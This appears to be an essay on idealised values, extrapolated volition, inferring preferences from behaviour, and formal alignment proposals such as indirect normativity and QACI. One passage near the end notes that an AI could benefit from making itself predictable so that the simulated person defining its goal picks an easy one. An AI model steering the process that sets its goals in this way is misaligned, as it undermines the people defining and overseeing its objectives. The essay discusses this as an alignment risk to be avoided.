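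In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine eating pork chops while a friend describes a man who keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate. The diner is horrified, then remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way, and feels nothing. On reflection, the diner finds that their sympathy depends on which animals their culture favours. Carlsmith denies that this settles what they care about. If they put down the pork chop because the pig suffers, then its suffering has moved them, even if they still feel no warmth towards it. He also says that "looking again", or attending closely to what is happening to the pig, may lead someone to see their earlier indifference as a kind of blindness. He admits that this pulls him towards believing in independent moral truths. Calling the indifference blindness is also awkward for his own view, since blindness normally means failing to see something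 that is there.

In a companion essay, Carlsmith asked why people should reflect at all if they make their own values. He compared ethics without independent truth to map-making with no territory. Part of his answer is that people can still be wrong about themselves. A man who owns slaves may sincerely say that he treats all men equally, and an argument can show him that he is wrong without appealing to an idealised self.

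It is less clear how a choice that creates a value differs from a coin toss, and Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of this. He observes that people are indifferent between two identical bales of hay but care whether they choose the puppies or the mirrors. However, a person can care a great deal about a choice and still have no good reason for the way they make it.

### Too many ideal selves

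Horne's *Too many cooks* (*Synthese*, 2022) offers a different way for the actual person to decide. Horne points out that idealising someone adds options as well as removing them, because people would love many things they have never tried, from kiwi fruit to Morris dancing. Philosophers often assume that it only narrows a person's options, as when a man learns that his gin is petrol.

The paper's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds the work stimulating and loves her comrades. Each of these selves is free of error, and some of them would find the others repulsive. Horne argues that resemblance to the present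 Greenie is no special reason to favour one of these selves, because idealisation was meant to correct her.

The ideal selves could vote. In a Borda count with four options, for instance, each self gives three points to its favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last, and the option with the most points wins. Horne thinks some voting rule could probably overcome the technical problems, such as ties. The more serious objection is that the real Greenie could never work out the result and might not care about it if she did.

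Horne's preferred solution is that Greenie should do what her ideal self would want her to do, where that self is whichever one she would choose to be. The chosen self acts as a trustee, with full discretion over how to serve her interests. Critics may ask why a confused and ill-informed person should make this choice. Horne answers that every candidate has already passed the tests of information and consistency, so the choice is up to her. If she would choose the eco-terrorist, that self's advice determines what she has reason to do.

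Horne therefore gives the actual person the same freedom as Carlsmith does, but uses it to restore an idealised self's authority. This depends on a choice that nobody can really make, since Greenie can't survey all her ideal selves. Horne accepts that the solution fails if there is no definite answer to which self she would choose, and there may well be none, because her choice could depend on which self she met first or how vividly someone described it. A program could give the real Greenie useful advice by showing her a few well-developed possibilities, but its choice of which ones to show would influence her decision.

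### Changes of mind that count as improvements

Defenders of idealisation can reply that people already treat some changes of mind as improvements. One reader of the 2021 essay gave the example of someone cold, tired and distracted, who will leave a hard philosophical question until they have rested because they expect to answer it better then. The reader added that people organise philosophy conferences for the same reason.

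This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all hypothetical selves deserve equal attention, but Carlsmith doesn't think that. He accepts that spending his resources on eating bricks would be a mistake for him, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to. The reply also shows that deferring to a better-placed self need not be arbitrary, since the tired person has reasons for trusting the rested one. But it doesn't establish which self to trust when none of them is tired or ignorant. Rested people have a good record on questions with checkable answers, but no such record can show whether the altruist should read the novel.

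Another reader agreed that idealisation fails as a definition but thought it a useful rule of thumb. This reader proposed taking small steps, with each improved self approving the next, but warned that even early steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith suggests that people may care about extending their values in a particular way because it is theirs, even if it isn't objectively correct. A defender of idealisation could use this to explain why some procedures have authority for a person and others don't. But he adds that people may not have a clear sense of what their own way is.

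Some defenders hope that most reasonable procedures would give much the same result, so the choice between them would hardly matter. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) considers a similar hope that different people's values would converge, and calls strong convergence of that kind a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Someone might still act as if the procedures will agree, reasoning that a person who ignores them misses something if they do agree, and that a person who defers to one of them loses nothing if they don't. A commenter on the 2021 essay rejected the second half of this argument. Someone without firm convictions may lose little by deferring, but the altruist has firm convictions, and if she defers to a procedure that happens to include the novel, she will lose something she now thinks is worth fighting for.

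## Whether there is one best life for a given person

Ana could run her family's farm, train as a surgeon or join a theatre company. If she asks a wise friend or a program which of these would be best for her, she assumes that the question has an answer. Carlsmith's doubts give her one reason to question that assumption, since different ways of improving her judgement might favour different lives. Even if everyone agreed on how to improve it, there might still be no single best life for her.

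### The best life as a maximum

Let *L* be the set of lives open to Ana, and let *P* be an idealisation procedure, so that *P*(Ana) is her idealised self. Write *x* ≽ *y* when that self ranks life *x* at least as high as life *y*, as a life for Ana. A life *b* is best for her when

*b* ≽ *y* for every *y* in *L*.

If a utility function *u* represents this ranking, *b* is a life that makes *u* as large as possible:

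*u*(*b*) = max *u*(*x*), taken over all *x* in *L*.

Two lives may tie for first place, but then Ana can toss a coin. Other failures are more serious.

Somebody has to decide which lives belong in *L*. If it contains only lives Ana has heard of, she is in the position of the orphan monk, who knew only the monastery. If it contains every life physically possible for a human, the best one may depend on a drug that nobody has invented. Ana also doesn't choose a whole life, only actions whose results are uncertain. Joining the theatre company might lead to fame, a broken leg or marriage, so useful advice requires a ranking of gambles as well as lives.

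The definition also needs a single procedure *P*. Carlsmith's candidates in *On the limits of idealized values* include full information, the removal of biases, and a process in which representatives of different perspectives argue, vote or bet. Suppose Ana would put the farm first if she were fully informed, but surgery first if her biases were removed. Each life is then best under one procedure, and "the best life for Ana" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a procedure.

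The idealised self must also be able to compare every pair of lives. If it ranks neither the farm nor the theatre above the other, the two lives might be exactly equal. A slight improvement to the farm, such as a better tractor, would test this. If the lives were equal, the improved farm should rank above the theatre. If it doesn't, they were not equal, and the ranking is incomplete. Neither life is then best, even if nothing in *L* is better than either, because a best life has to be at least as good as every other.

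A ranking can compare every pair of lives and still have no top. Suppose medicine could add any number of good years to Ana's life, each worth as much as the last, so that a life of *n* years has value *u* = *n*. No life is best, because a life one year longer is always better. This can happen even if each extra year adds less than the one before. If *u* = 1 − 1/*n*, the values run 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. This second case is much less troubling, because a life of 100 years comes within a hundredth of the limit, so Ana could settle for it and lose almost nothing. The first case has no such stopping point. If a person could tell only finitely many lives apart, a complete ranking without cycles must have a top, so the problem of endless improvement matters mainly to those who expect technology to remove the usual limits on human life.

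Finally, every life in *L* has to be Ana's. An operation that gave her body a contented stranger's memories and tastes might lead to a life that ranked very high, but it is hard to see how that life would be good for her. On one common view, a later person is Ana if enough memories, intentions and traits link the two. These links come in degrees, so a series of small changes could turn her into someone else without any one of them doing so, and any cut-off looks arbitrary. The choice of cut-off would hardly matter if her best life were an ordinary one, but a search for the highest-ranking life will tend to pick lives near the cut-off, because lives that alter her greatly include those with the largest capacity for enjoyment or achievement.

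Smaller changes also cause trouble. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. She is the same person in both lives, but her preferences depend on which one she leads. She could rely on her present preferences, but that would ignore those she will have when she is living with the result.

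### An adviser who has lived every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that no workable theory of a person's good can be built from the preferences that person would have if fully informed. crazy88 and a co-author set out four of his objections and ask whether they also apply to an AI that extrapolates one person's volition.

Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. Ana's outlook will change during her life, so there is a fully informed Ana at thirty, another at fifty and another at eighty, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh one Ana's wishes against another's. Anyone who thinks they would all agree has to argue for that.

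Two more objections concern how the adviser could get its information. Sobel held that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel later gave the example that a person who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. An adviser who lived Ana's possible lives one after another, remembering all of them, would therefore misjudge most of them. Sobel thought the most plausible alternative was to add amnesia. The adviser would live the farmer's life and forget it, then the surgeon's life and forget that, and so on, and recover all the memories at the end.

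His second objection is that the recovered memories may not resemble the lives as Ana lived them. As a farmer, Ana may find deep satisfaction in a good harvest. An adviser who suddenly remembers that harvest along with thousands of operations and opening nights has a very different outlook, and may be unable to appreciate what the harvest meant to her. His third objection is that the process might drive the adviser insane. Requiring the adviser to be sane may not solve this because, as crazy88 and the co-author point out, any adviser similar enough to Ana to speak for her might also go mad.

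The fourth objection is that the adviser might conclude that Ana would be better off dead. After enjoying perfect knowledge and reasoning, the adviser might see her ordinary life the way people see the prospect of severe brain damage. Sobel accepts that death can sometimes be good for a person, but he worries that the adviser would judge Ana's life by how far it falls below the adviser's own, when what matters is how good it is for her.

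More ordinary choices raise a version of the problem about experience. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (2022) describes a natural way to choose between a familiar life and a new kind of experience, such as having a first child. The person judges what each would be like and how valuable that would be, then decides. The philosopher L. A. Paul criticises this method because people can't know in advance what a new kind of experience will be like. Her criticism limits what Ana can work out before she joins the theatre, but there could still be a fact about how the lives compare. Sobel's argument, by contrast, challenges any theory that makes this fact depend on the verdict of someone who has experienced all of them.

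### Whether a fully informed self has a point of view

Sobel doubted that anyone could acquire all the experiences the theory requires. Rosati argued that someone who did might have no preferences left. Norlin (1995) explains this in a review that shares the title of Rosati's article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, by contrasting ways of life with flavours of ice cream. Someone can try liquorice and then peach without becoming a different sort of person. But a person normally has to be sensitive to appreciate from the inside a life of close attention to other people's feelings, and insensitive to appreciate a life of resolute indifference to them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely that it would have no character of its own from which to prefer either.

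Norlin thinks Rosati raises difficulties but doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible. People can understand outlooks they don't share, as novelists do, and keep their own preferences. But novelists understand those outlooks incompletely, and Rosati's argument is about complete understanding. Norlin suggests requiring only that people know everything they are capable of knowing. That version seems better, and it gives Ana an adviser with a recognisable character. However, the adviser will know some of her possible lives much better than others.

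Rosati also objected that, even if the adviser were possible, Ana might not care what it wanted for her. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much a blunt remark hurts, but an unsympathetic person may be unmoved by the wishes of an empathetic version of herself. Shemmer notes Rosati's related worry that becoming fully informed might change someone's personality enough to introduce repugnant traits.

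Rosati also objected that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. Ana's ideals therefore count in the calculation, but this doesn't determine how much weight they should have when they conflict with her other wants, as Fred's conscience conflicted with his hatred.

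Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised a different difficulty for Brandt's requirement that a person confront the relevant facts vividly. How a fact affects someone depends partly on how it is presented. Ana could learn about surgery from a film of a child waking after an operation, or from a surgeon's diary of a month of night shifts. Both could be accurate and vivid, yet the film could attract her to surgery and the diary could put her off it. Making each more vivid would only increase the conflict. Showing her both seems fairer, but somebody still has to decide how long she spends on each and which comes first.

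Velleman also pointed out that nobody can know everything without large changes to their mind, and that many different changes would make it possible. There may therefore be several answers to what a person would want if they knew everything, one for each set of changes.

### Comparing fewer lives

In 2009, Sobel still thought that informed desires offered the most plausible account of well-being. Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, calls the 1994 argument the most serious objection to subjectivism about value in thirty years, and reports that Sobel had since become more hopeful about two replies to it.

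One option is to compare lives two at a time, so that no single mind has to know them all. One adviser might know only the farm and surgery, and another only surgery and the theatre. If the resulting ranking contained no circles, a knockout contest could find the best of 1,000 lives in 999 comparisons, instead of comparing all 499,500 pairs. But the advisers' experiences will have changed them in different ways by the time they judge, so their verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. Bramble remains pessimistic about building a reasonably detailed ranking this way.

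The other reply is to score each life separately. An adviser would look only at Ana's preferences within the farmer's life, find that the life satisfies, say, 74 per cent of them, and do the same for the surgeon's life. No one would have to remember two lives at once. This method would also deal with Bykvist's example, because the married life and the single life would each get a score. Bramble objects that a person who doesn't know about other possible lives may be too easily satisfied with the one they have. The orphan monk, for example, could score 100 per cent. The scores also need a common scale, because if they are only percentages, a life with three modest wishes, all fulfilled, would outrank an ambitious life that fulfilled ninety wishes out of a hundred.

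### Heroin, and an adviser used to better things

In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want the strength of that future craving to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He would prefer an extrapolation that models how his present values judge his possible future experiences, including how much he now cares about fulfilling desires he doesn't yet have. Such an evaluator would not need to live the lives, so it would not need to forget them either.

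This answers Sobel's claim that the judge must have lived the life, but Yudkowsky himself says it mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere. Someone still has to specify how a person's present values apply to their future desires. Most people want to discount the heroin addict's enthusiasm but give some weight to the pleasure the monk would discover in cooking, although his present values favour the monastery. A rule based on present values handles the addict well but may fail the monk, while a rule based on later enthusiasm does the reverse. Treating the two cases differently requires a view about which changes in a person's desires are improvements.

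Yudkowsky traced Sobel's fourth objection to a known quirk of human judgement. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose Ana's life is worth 20 on some scale, a change could raise it to 30, and her adviser's own life is worth 100. Ana would see the change as a gain of 10. To the adviser, a life at 30 is a loss of 70, which would hurt as much as a gain of 140 to 175 would please. If the adviser imagined feeling that loss every day, and imagined death as feeling nothing, it might think Ana would be better off dead.

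Judging by position in this way also produces circular preferences, so Yudkowsky argued that any sound extrapolation would have to remove it anyway. The adviser would then put all the outcomes on one scale, with death at 0, Ana's present life at 20 and the improved life at 30, and would know that Ana would enjoy the improvement. This reply is good if the adviser's contempt comes only from the contrast with its own life, but less effective if the adviser has come to think that lives without great art or mathematics are worth very little, because the low score then comes from its values.

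Another commenter thought that an adviser so much better off than Ana would want to raise her to its own level, and argued that this must be possible because something has already turned Ana into the adviser. But a program might do that only in a model, which is very different from changing a living brain. The proposal also raises the question of identity again. If the change is large enough to give Ana the adviser's outlook, she may have as much reason to fear it as to want it.

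### A parliament for one person

crazy88 and the co-author propose replacing the single adviser who lives every life with a parliament. A program would simulate several versions of Ana, extrapolated from different starting ages and along different paths, and appoint some of them as members. The members would vote on choices and make trades with one another. The idea adapts a model of Bostrom's for handling conflicting moral views. All the members here are versions of Ana; a parliament of different people would raise further problems.

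The authors think Bostrom's parliament avoids three of Sobel's objections. It offers a way to combine the many voices, and it avoids the two objections to amnesia because nobody undergoes any. They are less sure that it avoids the fourth, since every member might look down on the actual Ana. Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic in his comment, calling the parliament the best model anyone had offered. He said the only limit on the number of voices was how many the available computers could model.

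The authors also identify some problems. No member has lived every life, so members may misjudge lives they haven't led. Picking members at random might produce "a vote by the mad" if most of Ana's possible paths would drive her insane. And simulations accurate enough to speak for Ana might be conscious beings to whom the program's makers would have moral obligations. These problems are serious for the parliament as a definition of Ana's good, but less serious for it as a way of finding out about her good, which is all its authors want from it.

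One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts one as the final solution to conflicts between people. To see why the question matters, suppose three extrapolated versions of Ana rank her three lives as follows.

| Version of Ana | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Farm (A) | Surgery (B) | Theatre (C) |
| Two | Surgery (B) | Theatre (C) | Farm (A) |
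| Three | Theatre (C) | Farm (A) | Surgery (B) |

Versions One and Three prefer the farm to surgery, Versions One and Two prefer surgery to the theatre, and Versions Two and Three prefer the theatre to the farm. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Each version has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, a result that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

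If the parliament votes on two lives and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which life wins. Theatre wins if the first vote is between the farm and surgery, the farm wins if it is between surgery and theatre, and surgery wins if it is between theatre and the farm. The Borda count does not resolve this, because all three lives tie at three points.

Trading doesn't automatically break the circle. One and Two could agree on surgery, but Three could then offer One the farm, which both prefer to surgery. Two could respond by offering Three the theatre, and One could then offer Two surgery again. They will settle on something only if a rule makes agreements binding or ends the bargaining, and the choice of Ana's life then depends partly on that rule. Trade works better when there are several things to bargain over. For example, the members might agree on the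 farm with summers in an amateur theatre, if that life is available and each likes it enough.

Strength of preference can also break the circle. Suppose One gives the farm 10 points, surgery 9 and the theatre 0. Two gives surgery 10, the theatre 5 and the farm 0. Three gives the theatre 10, the farm 2 and surgery 0. Surgery wins with 19 points, against 15 for the theatre and 12 for the farm. But if Three feels everything twice as strongly, its scores should double, and the theatre wins with 25. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that, even with exact numbers for each version, it is unclear how to compare the numbers one person would give at different times.

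Circles may be uncommon. If three voters each ranked three options at random, the chance of a circle would be about 6 per cent (12 of the 216 possible combinations). The risk grows with the number of options, and a person has a great many possible lives. But versions of Ana share a childhood and many tastes, so their rankings should be more alike than random ones.

### Whether different paths of reflection meet

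There are reasons to expect that different paths of careful reflection would lead Ana to different values, though no one can test this over a whole life. If every path led her to much the same values, the parliament would have few disagreements to settle.

Becoming cleverer means improving several abilities, and a version of Ana who first got better at mathematics might read different books from one who first got better at understanding people. Even if both read the same books, they might read them in a different order and take different things from them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers considered moral cases affected their judgements, even though philosophers have more practice at this kind of reflection than most people.

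An effect of order on single judgements might fade over years of reflection, or it might grow as each judgement influenced the next. A program could test this by giving a model of Ana the same material in many orders and seeing what stayed the same. The program could not try every order, because even ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders.

If each version of Ana could experience the lives exactly as Ana would, they should mostly agree on which life feels best to live, because they would be reporting the same feelings. They have less reason to agree on which life they want for her. Two versions could both find life on the farm the most pleasant, and one could still want Ana to be a surgeon.

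Majority preferences cannot run in a circle, even among members who disagree, if their rankings all fit a single line on which each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Ana's lives might run from settled to adventurous in the order farm, surgery, theatre. Versions One and Two fit this line, but Three doesn't, because it likes the theatre most and still prefers the farm to surgery. If discussion led Three to rank surgery second, surgery would beat both other lives by two votes to one.

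So a parliament whose members talked to each other might avoid circles even if they never agreed. But talking might not move their rankings towards a single line, and the winner would depend partly on how the discussion went.

### Making do with a partial ranking

A program might not need to find Ana's best life. It could treat one life as better for her than another only when every reasonable procedure, and every extrapolated version of her, ranks it higher. Suppose all three versions of Ana rank a fourth life, spent in prison for a pointless theft, below the farm, surgery and the theatre. The program can advise against the theft and leave the other three lives unranked. It can also recommend things that would improve all three, such as treating her asthma and keeping in touch with her sister.

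A partial ranking of lives would be enough for much practical advice, because people rarely need to choose among all possible lives. A surgeon who is considering part-time work, for example, wants to compare two similar futures. A gap in the ranking isn't necessarily a defect in a theory of the good either. The facts about which life is better for someone may be imprecise, in the same way that no sensible account of baldness gives the exact number of hairs at which it begins.

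The program would still need a rule for deciding which versions of Ana count. If it required unanimity and included a version extrapolated along a path of heroin addiction, that version's vote might stop it from advising against heroin. A lower threshold would help, but one that is too low can make the group's preferences circular again. With three options, more than two-thirds of the versions must agree, which is why two votes out of three were not enough in the parliament. In general, *k* options require a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k*. Any circle among them has at most *k* steps, and fewer than one voter in *k* would disagree with each step, so at least one voter would have to agree with every step and have circular preferences of their own. With ten options, the program would need the support of more than nine-tenths of the versions.

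Gaps in a ranking can also leave someone worse off if they choose one step at a time. Suppose Ana has the farm with the new tractor. The program can't rank that life against the theatre, so it doesn't warn her when she leaves for the theatre. Later she gets the chance to return to the farm, but without the tractor. The program can't rank this against the theatre either, so it doesn't warn her when she accepts, and she ends up with a life that every version of her considers worse than the one she started with. To prevent this, the program would have to keep a record of the options she has given up and warn her before she chooses something clearly worse than one of them.

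## Whether a program could work out a person's values in principle

To rank even a few of Ana's possible lives, a program has to know what she values, and she can't just give it a list. In his 2013 comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky outlined how a program might infer a person's values from their decisions. He didn't expect anyone to write the steps as ordinary code, which he had called "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" in 2004. He said then that he had in mind a generally intelligent AI whose makers would teach it to do the work.

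### Model, separate, substitute, run again

His method would get the thirsty woman water instead of bleach. It has four steps, each of which can fail. The AI models how a person decides, separates the values in the model from the beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again.

Yudkowsky thought building the model was straightforward in principle. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, takes every computer program that reproduces the observations so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and combines their predictions by weight. No computer can carry this out, and even a perfect predictor might be useless for the later steps. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2011) pointed out that if the whole universe has a short description, the best description of a person's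 behaviour may consist mostly of the description of the universe, in which case the model would predict Ana but contain nothing about her in particular.

Separating values from beliefs is harder, because many thoughts are a mixture of the two. Suppose Harriet thinks the colleague she dislikes is a show-off. Her thought is partly a belief about how he behaves and partly an expression of her dislike. Whether a program corrected the thought or kept it would depend on whether it classed it as a belief or a value.

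Replacing a person's beliefs with more accurate ones can leave a value with nothing to apply to. Fred hoped to become a celestial being of pure energy, but no such beings exist. The program has to decide what comes closest to his hope, which might be freedom from hatred or a very long life. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI researcher, discusses how to extend a concept to situations it was not made for. For example, after the discovery of special relativity, physicists could reasonably extend Newton's concept of mass to a quantity that grows with speed or to one that doesn't.

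The last step applies the model in conditions where no one has tested it. Observers can check predictions about Fred as he is, but not about a Fred who has all of an AI's knowledge. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and thought that changing a belief and running the model forward would not be enough to produce consistent values.

### One choice of box, three explanations

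Fred takes box A, which is empty, instead of box B, which contains a diamond. At least three explanations fit his choice, so behaviour is a poor guide to values.

| Explanation | What Fred wants | What he believes | How he chooses | Box that would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | A diamond | The diamond is in A | Takes the box he expects to like most | B |
| Odd taste | An empty box | The diamond is in B | Takes the box he expects to like most | A |
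| Bad habit | A diamond | The diamond is in B | Takes the box he expects to like least | B |

More evidence helps up to a point. If somebody opens both boxes and Fred switches to B, only the false belief explains the switch. If he still takes A, the false belief no longer fits, but no further choice of boxes can tell the odd taste from the bad habit. Let *u* be +1 for the diamond and −1 for an empty box. If Fred has the bad habit, he scores the boxes by *u* and takes the lowest. If he has the odd taste, he scores them by −*u* and takes the highest. The box with the lowest *u* always has the highest −*u*, so he makes the same choice either way.

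The Fred who switched to B has a double of the same kind, who hates diamonds and always takes the box he expects to like least. Asking Fred what he wants doesn't rule out the double, because answering is behaviour too, and the double would give whichever answer served him worst. Fred's behaviour therefore gives no reason to reject the double, even though nobody would take the double seriously.

Two accounts of what Fred wants can predict the same behaviour and still imply opposite advice about which box to hand him. In physics, having two theories that always make the same predictions would hardly matter, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, they are interchangeable for making predictions.

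Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer goals from behaviour. A policy π gives the action a person takes in every situation. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants, by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and false beliefs. The pair (*p*, *R*) explains the person if

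*p*(*R*) = π.

According to the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof takes *p* to be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Collecting more data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows π perfectly.

Minimising the worst-case loss doesn't help much either. With scores of +1 and −1, the wrong box leaves Fred 2 points worse off than the right one. A program that tosses a coin leaves him 1 point worse off on average, whichever box he prefers, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the program does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

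### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Fred would ever do is a million bits long. No explanation of Fred can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also reproduces his behaviour. But three absurd explanations are barely any longer:

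- Fred wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- Whatever Fred does is what he most wants at that moment, and he always does what he most wants.
- Whatever Fred does is what he least wants at that moment, and he always does what he least wants.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Fred's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to describe such details correctly. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

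Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, so a short, sensible explanation might still turn up. Even then, its mirror image would be almost as short, since reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs. If those add ten bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the mirror image would be 1,024 times less likely. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and in another reasonable language the mirror image might be shorter. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the absurd explanations. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't either, because the simplest one belongs to the explanation in which Fred wants nothing.

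The theorem shows that nobody could learn Fred's values from his behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, however powerful their computer. It doesn't rule out that he has definite values.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions that did not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a program given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

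Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose well apart from random slips. In the usual version, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power *u*(A) − *u*(B), so the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds. This rules out the Fred with the bad habit, since random slips would not all go the same way. But the assumption handles systematic mistakes badly. If a misleading label makes Fred take the empty box nine times out of ten, the program calculates that he values an empty box about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than a diamond.

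Researchers can also make assumptions about beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how choices depend on a person's rewards, their beliefs about what will happen next, and how heavily they discount the future, but choices alone don't reveal all three. Sometimes the reward is obvious, as when a player is serving and gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can then infer the player's beliefs, given some restrictions on the form those beliefs can take. If the reward isn't obvious, they can assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which makes the rewards easier to infer.

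These two approaches give opposite results for Fred. If he wants a diamond, his choice shows that he thinks it is in box A, but if he knows where the diamond is, his choice shows that he likes empty boxes. Assuming that beliefs are accurate is especially risky in a program for extrapolating volition, because its main purpose is to correct false beliefs.

Another option is to assume that people improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer could infer the preferences of a learner that chooses badly at first. In one version, the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, the learner gradually settles into choosing well apart from random slips. They prove guarantees for some inference methods in these settings, and show that in other cases no guarantee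 is possible. If Fred faced the boxes every day and took B more and more often, the trend would suggest that he wanted diamonds. Choices that people make only once or twice, such as whether to train as a surgeon, show no such trend.

A program could instead learn how people go wrong from cases in which it already has their goals, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. It might learn from thousands of people hunting for diamonds that labels mislead them, and allow for this when inferring what Fred wants. Somebody first has to say what the people in those cases wanted, which is easy if they were playing a game but much harder if they were trying to live well.

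Researchers don't always state such assumptions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. Those papers still depend on some view of how preferences relate to values, but the reader has to guess what it is.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money, and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence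 that she probably will. The call fits both explanations, though the goals are opposites. But an observer who could read Alice's reasoning would see whether she was studying the cards or Bob, and whether she called because she thought her chance of winning was above a half or below it.

Examining her reasoning works only if the observer knows what its parts represent. Brains have no labels like the ones a programmer may give variables, such as "probability of winning". An AI with a complete readout of Fred's brain would know much more than the observer in the theorem, but it would still have to work out which activity was a belief about box A and which was a desire for what was in it. Examining a person's reasoning is still probably the best way to break the tie, because it adds evidence instead of only an assumption.

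### Four attempts at a precise definition

Some researchers have tried to define a person's idealised values exactly and leave an AI to estimate the result. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, imagined an emulation of a person (a computer copy of their mind) in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources. The copy can think for as long as it likes and build whatever tools it needs. Its final output defines the utility that the AI tries to maximise. Nobody has to run the process, since an AI can reason about the output as a mathematician reasons about a calculation too long to carry out.

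Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. The main objection is that the AI would have to guess the output, and it is hard to say what makes a guess about a million years of thought valid without specifying the goal in some other way.

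The copy might also reason about the AI waiting for its answer. The AI could then gain by being predictable in ways that led the copy to choose an easy goal. Giving the copy no outside information would reduce this danger, but the copy might still infer that the AI existed. Isolation also puts the copy in something like the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is a proposal by the researcher Tamsin Leake. A computer generates a large random file, the "question", and sends it to the user, who thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the "answer". After this real exchange, the AI begins to pursue a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different. For example, the AI could consider how the user would have responded to a request to define human values, then how the same user would have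 improved that answer, and so on until the user declared the work finished. Ten thousand such days amount to 27 years of thought, but on each day the user would know about the earlier work only what the previous answer contained.

The AI needs to know which file in which universe counts as the question, though Leake's proposal doesn't need a mathematical description of the user's brain. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* considers different ways of extracting the file from a mathematical model of the world and replacing it with another, and gives more weight to those that are simple and quick to compute. Where several moments in time fit, the formula takes the closest, so that an attacker can't easily plant a copy of the file for the AI to consult instead. Each answer also carries a signature 2³¹ bits long, about 268 megabytes, which ties it to its question.

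The main objection is that the AI may still locate the wrong thing. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an extraction method that works in one world would return "garbage" nearly every time in arbitrary other worlds. The hope is that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise.

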